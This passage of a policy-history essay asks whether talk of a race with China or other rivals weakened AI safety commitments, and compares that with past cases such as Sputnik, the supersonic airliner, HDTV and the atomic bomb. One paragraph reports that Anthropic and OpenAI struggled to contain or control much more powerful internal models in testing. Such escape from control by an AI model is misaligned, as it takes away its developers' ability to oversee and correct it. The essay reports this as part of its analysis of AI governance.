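Race framing may still have contributed indirectly, by making regulation less likely. In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth first. If talk of a race with China helped create that climate, it also helped weaken Anthropic's promise, even if the competitors that worried Anthropic were American.

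But Anthropic also had technical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. More thorough laboratory studies took so long that better models were available by the time they finished. And the strongest security standard RAND had described was "currently not possible" for any company to meet. Anthropic also had a motive to blame circumstances, because it was going back on a promise.

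Anthropic's original promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to do so if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. DeepSeek released R1 and Trump returned to office three months later, so neither event can explain why Anthropic began making its promises depend on its rivals.

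Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not reduce any protections it already had. They had doubted that it would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If they are right, the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because a cautious company can persuade its rivals to slow down only if they believe its promises.

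The new policy also includes commitments for situations in which caution would put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage. If Anthropic is about to build a model that can do the work of large teams of top researchers, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor close to building such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them. The commitment to delay is similar to the 2013 race model, in which a team uses its lead for safety work. But neither commitment covers the most dangerous case in that model, when a careless rival is close behind. In cases the commitments don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

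### Weapons and shorter tests

Google is the clearest example of a company using race framing to explain a change in its own principles. On February 4, 2025, it removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a company blog post explaining the new principles that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They did not name China in that passage, but it is the obvious rival.

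The announcement came eight days after DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, but Google had probably been working on the change for longer. Google also had a commercial reason. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all made deals or changed their rules in 2024 so that the American military or its contractors could use their models, and Google's promise limited its ability to compete for that work. The promise covered how people could use Google's AI, not how carefully the company tested it, so dropping it did not directly reduce safety research.

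The best evidence of reduced safety work concerns testing at OpenAI, and the pressure there seems to have come from American competitors. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly pressed its safety team to "speed through" tests of a new model to meet a launch date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, attributes this to competition between "domestic developers" for the huge profits they expect from general AI. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. It named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as competitors.

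Shorter tests can be as good as longer ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revised framework that month, said that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training. It was therefore building automated tests that could keep up, while experts continued to do slower, deeper studies. Automation can save time when testers already know which questions to ask, but it helps less in finding a danger that nobody has thought of, which may take people weeks of experimenting.

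Executives are much more willing to name China when they discuss who should build AGI than in their companies' safety frameworks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states such as China. The difference may be partly due to audience. Warning about China can win over an official who controls permits or export rules, but an outside expert reading a safety framework is more likely to ask whether the safeguards work.

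### Can competition make companies safer?

Companies also copy one another's precautions. Anthropic says it published its first framework partly to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one. OpenAI notes that two of the reports it now requires have parallels in Anthropic's framework, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which dangers to track.

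These frameworks spread partly through imitation and partly through promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from both sides of the supposed race, including China's Zhipu, promised governments that they would publish one. Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy to justify weakening their own promises, without adopting the extra reporting that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

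Anthropic has tried to encourage companies to copy each other's safer practices. It now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is clearly better than its own and costs about the same. The promise doesn't cover more expensive protections, which are the ones companies are most tempted to skip.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to make misuse harder. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous version had scored only 33 percent, so the new model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot's decision shows that a company trying to catch up with the leaders will sometimes accept a worse score for the sake of safety, though it does not show that competition made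 the company more careful.

### The call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI developers signed a letter in July asking the government to create ways to control the pace of development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed. An Anthropic researcher also resigned, warning about the threat to humanity.

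In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 11, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei thought progress would still seem fast after a slowdown, but said work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Amodei also argued that commercial incentives made the risks worse, and warned that a company that refused to build AI might leave it to "authoritarian powers".

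ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the three parts of Amodei's plan. First, leading developers would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. The developers would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, although Amodei acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be hard.

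Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rivals to test models before releasing them would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

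Amodei still believed the United States was in a race with China but thought it could go more slowly. Critics disputed both claims. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserted, rather than showed, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, which also depends heavily on factories, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

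Companies normally can't agree to hold back their products, because antitrust law treats that as collusion. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let companies slow down together. Congress had relaxed antitrust law in 1984 for a different reason, to let American computer companies work together to keep up with Japan.

Altman agreed the same day. He called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. He added that the company did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust waiver before working on safety. Musk also supported a slowdown. Earlier in the year, Semafor had reported that Hassabis and Amodei both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

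The executives had selfish reasons to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would suit the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. Karpf accepts that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but doubts that the companies should be allowed to police themselves. Self-interest explains Altman's and Musk's support less easily, since their companies had more to gain from overtaking Anthropic. Their support fits the 2026 model, in which every firm can benefit from rules that bind all of them. They also gave up little by stating their support publicly.

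### Trump's answer and what followed

Trump responded on September 13, telling reporters that America was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were raising the subject and warning of "things that won't happen".

Race framing was clearly part of Trump's answer, but it may not have been the deciding factor. He had dismissed fears of human extinction a few days earlier, and someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has no reason to slow down, whether or not China is close behind. Even after his refusal, leading developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked, as ABC News notes. But coordinating without an antitrust waiver would be legally risky, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers and investors. Trump's talk of a race with China therefore helped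 keep American companies competing to develop AI quickly.

The clearest early steps were ones each company could take alone. Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with badges and laptops could check whether testing gets shorter before a big launch, which outsiders can now learn only from leaks. They could not delay a release unless a company or a law gave them that power. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That could ease some of the pressure from investors, though a company can have many reasons to postpone a share sale.

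In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken toward them. Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. That autumn, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI incidents but did not agree to limit the speed of development.

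On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

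Keeping a model internal would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but it would not end the race, because the company could still use the model to help build the next one. Outsiders might also know less about how quickly AI was advancing. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

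## How far can the historical evidence be trusted?

The historical evidence is good enough to show that alarm about a rival affected particular decisions, but not to show how often this happens. Most of it comes from four famous alarms, which are famous partly because large programs followed them. Three cases with less clear-cut outcomes suggest that race framing works best when it supports something a government already wants to do, and that it often fails once people can see what they will have to give up for the race.

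### Labels, memories and stand-ins

People often decide that an event was a turning point only after they know what came next. The description of AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment spread in July 2017, when China published its AI plan, sixteen months after the match against Lee Sedol. By then, anyone explaining the plan had a reason to look for a dramatic beginning. Actions taken at the time are better evidence, such as the workshop Chinese military thinkers held on the match the month after it was played. Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment within a week of its release, so hindsight didn't affect his judgment, though his firm's investments might have.

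Memoirs are often the only evidence of what people said in private, and memoirists usually have a stake in the story. Robert Cooper's account of using Japan to sell DARPA's computing program makes him look shrewd. It is believable mainly because successive drafts of the plan support it.

Some of the best-known stories about the atomic bomb have no such support. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves meant it, Germany was not his main concern. But Rotblat wrote this about forty years later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons, and did not vouch for the wording: "Whatever his exact words, his real meaning was clear."

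Official documents can also make the past look more consistent than it was. IEER's *Always the Target* quotes a memo of April 23, 1945, in which Groves told the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Germany was about to collapse, so Groves had little reason to dwell on earlier fears of a German bomb. The memo also can't show why the project began, because a government could build a bomb out of fear of one enemy and plan to drop it on another.

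Good records do not help much when several causes act together. For example, DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. Even a complete account of what officials said about R1 would not show what the new administration would have done if R1 had not been released.

The older episodes are also weaker evidence because nobody worked on AI safety as a field before the 2010s. Something else has to be measured in its place, and the choice of measure can decide the answer. Someone who judges the alarm over Sputnik by the missile build-up will conclude that it made the world more dangerous, while someone who judges it by the pause in nuclear testing may conclude the opposite. DARPA's 1983 budget had no line for safety, but this may be more because few people knew how to do such research than because of fear of Japan.

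### Critics have aims too

Abiri argues that the case for giving up regulation survives because it suits companies, which want freedom from oversight, and politicians, who want simple stories. That may be true, but it doesn't make the case wrong, and critics of race framing have interests of their own. Many of them think AI could cause a catastrophe, so they have reason to want the main argument against slowing down to fail. Some, such as Transformer, also depend on donors who share that worry.

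Critics can overstate their case as well. Abiri writes that deregulation "guarantees we'll deploy AGI systems we cannot control", which no evidence about past technologies could establish. Abiri also argues that rules can speed up innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This counters the claim that any rule will be ruinous, but the effects of limiting factory emissions may be a poor guide to the effects of delaying an AI model's release.

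The critics also rely on one another. Abiri cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay for the claim that the race story benefits interested parties. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others to show that the story has taken hold in America. Transformer's investigation also drew on joint work with him, and two of Rendall's co-authors had already written *Against racing to AGI*. These publications may all be right, but they don't independently confirm one another.

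Finally, critics choose convenient examples, just as the people who invoke Sputnik do. They often cite the missile gap because it didn't exist. But governments have also underestimated rivals, and a list of imaginary gaps would leave those cases out. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes how the United States correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. American experts then thought that the Soviet Union could not build one before 1953, and they were wrong by almost four years.

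### An airliner that lost its race

Anyone who studies only the alarms that led to big programs will overestimate how often alarms have that effect. Congress, for example, cancelled the American supersonic airliner even though two rival aircraft were already flying.

President Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, a day after Pan Am ordered the Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, he publicly acknowledged that competition from across the Atlantic had spurred his decision, and said in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." The private remark matched his public explanation, so that explanation was probably not just a sales pitch of the kind Cooper later described. However, officials denied that Pan Am's decision had prompted the announcement, and they had been studying the idea for some time.

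The economic case for the supersonic transport was weak. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), an online copy of a chapter from the 1970s, reports that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the program. Kennedy told Congress that the government might have to stop or redirect the project if engineers couldn't solve the technical problems, the plane couldn't cover its costs, or its sonic boom disturbed too many people.

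By 1969 all three problems had appeared. Boeing had abandoned its swing-wing design, and the plane's planned weight had more than doubled. In a 1964 test, the government had subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people filed complaints. One of President Nixon's review panels also found that the foreign threat was not materializing, because the Concorde would be noisy and expensive to run. Nixon continued the program anyway and still justified it as a race, saying that he wanted America to keep leading the world in air transport.

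Race framing did not work as well in Congress for the supersonic transport (SST). Critics, including a volunteer group that the scientist William Shurcliff ran in his spare time, had made the plane's sonic boom a national issue, and many candidates had to take a position on it in the 1970 elections. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Nixon's administration tried to revive the plane that May, but the Senate rejected it by 58 to 37, according to the Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

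For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to find out why Congress had rejected the plane. Bell concluded that neither cost nor environmental concern would have been enough alone to defeat it. Many members who had turned against the plane still liked the idea but thought it cost too much. Several who had moved the other way cited the Concorde or said that American airlines would otherwise have to buy foreign planes. The race argument therefore won some votes, but too few to save the plane.

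These answers need some caution because the members were explaining their votes about three years later, and so few answered the first set of ten questions that Bell had to send a shorter one. But Bell checked their explanations against recorded votes and newsletters they had written at the time.

The debate also partly parallels AI safety, because much of the opposition concerned harm that nobody had proved. Russell Train, Nixon's chief environmental adviser, testified that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. Senator William Spong of Virginia told Bell that if the evidence was inconclusive, he would side with the environmentalists until someone proved them wrong. Supporters replied that America should build the plane because other countries would care less about the environment. People now make the same argument for staying ahead in AI.

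Race framing got the airliner started, but couldn't save it once members of Congress knew the price and voters could imagine the noise. The plane was also easier to cancel because it had no military purpose. Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky told Bell that he had opposed it after learning that the armed forces had no use for it. Losing this race also did less damage than supporters had feared. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* reports that Senator Barry Goldwater wrongly predicted that the United States would lose its world lead in building airframes within ten years.

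### The television war

Fear of Japan helped DARPA win money for computing in 1983, but it did not lead to a large American program for high-definition television (HDTV) in 1989. The American Electronics Association, a trade group, asked the government for $1 billion in loans and loan guarantees, $300 million for research and $50 million to develop standards. It warned that American companies would lose ground in computer chips and personal computers unless they supplied half of the country's HDTV market.

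Congress had its budget office check this claim. Webre (1989), in *The Scope of the High-Definition Television Market and Its Implications for Competitiveness*, found that the HDTV market would probably be too small to have such an effect. World sales of electronic equipment had grown by $54 billion in 1988 alone, while forecasts put the whole world market for HDTV sets and recorders below $30 billion in 2010. Webre noted that HDTV might deserve support for other reasons, such as jobs or prestige.

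The George H. W. Bush administration considered a central program and then rejected it. In September 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Mosbacher Quashed on HDTV* (1989) quoted an anonymous congressional source saying that the White House had reprimanded the commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, as "a renegade promoting industrial policy". Physics Today's *Future of Electronics Companies at Stake in Development of New TV Systems* (1991) reports that officials who disagreed got the message to fall into line or leave, and that HDTV was also an important factor in the departure of DARPA's director, Craig Fields. An opinion piece, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit*, instead emphasizes DARPA's investment in the company Gazelle, which critics also attacked as industrial policy.

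Comparing HDTV with DARPA's Strategic Computing program is helpful because Japan was the rival in both cases. Fear of Japan persisted in 1989, when the government was still helping to fund the chipmakers' consortium Sematech. But Strategic Computing was a military program, and it reached Congress while Reagan was expanding the defense budget. Most of the money requested for HDTV would have helped companies manufacture televisions, a kind of help the White House opposed on principle. DARPA did get $30 million over three years for display technology with possible military uses. Alarm about Japan could add support to a policy the administration already favored, but it couldn't overcome the objection to helping manufacturers.

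The United States declined to spend the money but did not lose the contest over high-definition television (HDTV). In June 1990 General Instrument, an American maker of cable equipment, surprised the industry by announcing an all-digital system. Hart, a political scientist, writes that America's choice of a digital standard also surprised supporters of HDTV in Europe and Japan, who had committed to partly analog systems. Europe dropped its system in 1993. Japanese broadcasters and companies had reportedly spent more than $1 billion on theirs (Los Angeles Times, *Once a Leader in TV Technology, Japan Now Lags in Digital Race*).

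This outcome shows that spending first and spending most do not always win, but it does not prove that a government can safely ignore its rivals. American regulators were running a contest to choose a standard, and their committee's chairman later recalled that they had noticed the research in Japan and Europe. Some of the main competitors were European companies with American operations.

### A bomb project without a German bomb

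The race to build the atomic bomb turned out to be one-sided. For most of the war, the American project's scientists and managers believed they were racing Germany. That was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and the German government had started its research first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* explains that the Americans pulled far ahead from about 1941 without knowing it.

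In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German atomic bomb program had never got beyond research. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The Americans carried on and tested their first bomb the following July.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944, because he had joined only to deter Hitler. He later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral doubts at all. CERN Courier reports that many scientists had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, but few questioned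 whether to continue their work.

The government was still fighting Japan, which gave it a strong reason to continue regardless of Germany, so this case does not prove that a race cannot stop once begun. Goudsmit's finding also left some fear of a German bomb, which disappeared only when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium in April 1945, three months before the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes the change of focus from Germany to Japan as gradual.

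It seems safe to conclude only that race framing can matter most at the start, when a government decides whether to commit money and people. By the time someone disproves the original fear about the rival, the project may have acquired other purposes that keep it going.

### Grading the evidence

These grades rate how good the evidence is that race framing made a difference, not how large or harmful the effect was.

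| Episode and change | After the alarm? | Documents link them? | Rival explanations | Comparison case? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik: NASA and larger budgets, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Partial: budgets before the launch | Good |
| Fifth Generation: DARPA's computing program, 1983 | Yes for the vote, unclear for the idea | Yes | Strong | Yes: HDTV | Fair |
| AlphaGo: China's AI plan, 2017 | Yes | Barely | Strong | None | Poor |
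| DeepSeek: American retreat from safety rules, 2025 | Only in part | Mostly after the fact | Very strong | Partial: Britain | Poor |
| Testing order: delay and shorter review, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes: the June order | Good for the delay, fair for the shorter review |

The Sputnik evidence gets a good grade because Eisenhower resisted a civilian space agency and a larger defense budget before accepting both. The education act alone would get only a fair grade, since his administration had begun planning to support science teaching before the launch.

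The evidence on Japan is moderately strong. A leading congressional staff member cited the Japanese threat in asking for more money, but Congress was funding a general defense buildup when it gave DARPA the amount it had requested. The failure of the HDTV campaign makes it less likely that fear of Japan alone would have secured the money.

The evidence linking AlphaGo to the Chinese plan is weak because it depends heavily on two unnamed advisers, and Chinese agencies were already working on AI. The plan's effect on American officials is a separate claim and is better documented.

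The most important decision came before the alarm over DeepSeek, and a change of government explains most of the later decisions. Britain heard the same news and kept testing models for severe dangers, but it was not competing for first place in AI.

The evidence on the 2026 order is unusually direct, because Trump named China as a reason within hours of hearing the argument from David Sacks. The June order also provides something close to a controlled comparison, since the president and the rival were the same and the text was almost identical. The evidence that race framing shortened the review is weaker, because companies also wanted a shorter review for business reasons.

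### How researchers could do better

Comparing drafts is probably the most promising way to study a single decision. Researchers would record the rival named, the funding proposed and the rules included in each draft. If the rival changes but the policy stays the same, as happened with DARPA's plan in 1982 and 1983, the race is more likely to have been a way to promote the policy than a reason for it. If the policy changes after a warning about a rival, the warning may have had an effect. For the 2026 order, the most useful records would be drafts from the twelve days between the cancellation and the signing, along with notes on who asked for a 30-day review.

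Those papers may take years to appear. The Nixon administration kept one unfavorable review of the supersonic airliner secret until long after Congress had cancelled the plane. Drafts also leave out telephone calls, and a call mattered most on May 21, 2026. Researchers would therefore need to interview people soon afterward, while they still remember the order of events.

A study of congressional hearings could help show how often race framing works. It could code every hearing on AI since 2020, when the best counts of race talk in the news stop, using readers who do not know how the members later voted. It should include bills that died and record when each member first took a position. A senator who starts talking about China only after announcing opposition to a bill is probably justifying a decision already made. Bell's study suggests that it would also be useful to question members who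 changed sides. Researchers should do this within weeks, not three years later.

Experiments could separate the effect of race framing from the effect of a speaker's access. Researchers might send state legislators the same summary of an AI testing bill, randomly adding a paragraph about China, a paragraph about costs, or nothing. They could then count how many asked for a briefing or offered to sponsor the bill, which would be more informative than asking for an opinion. Low response rates would be a problem. In 1974 several congressional offices told Bell they refused questionnaires from anyone but constituents. A researcher's memo is also much less persuasive than a call from a trusted adviser.

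None of these methods would solve the problem of choosing famous cases. The airliner and HDTV show that an alarm can fail, but two failures are not enough to estimate a failure rate. To estimate one, researchers would have to list every technology that members of Congress have called a race since 1957, before looking at what happened to its budget or its rules. In the first week of the next alarm, they could also record which bills were already pending, what agencies had already requested and what each side expected to happen, so that nobody could adjust the baseline after learning the outcome.
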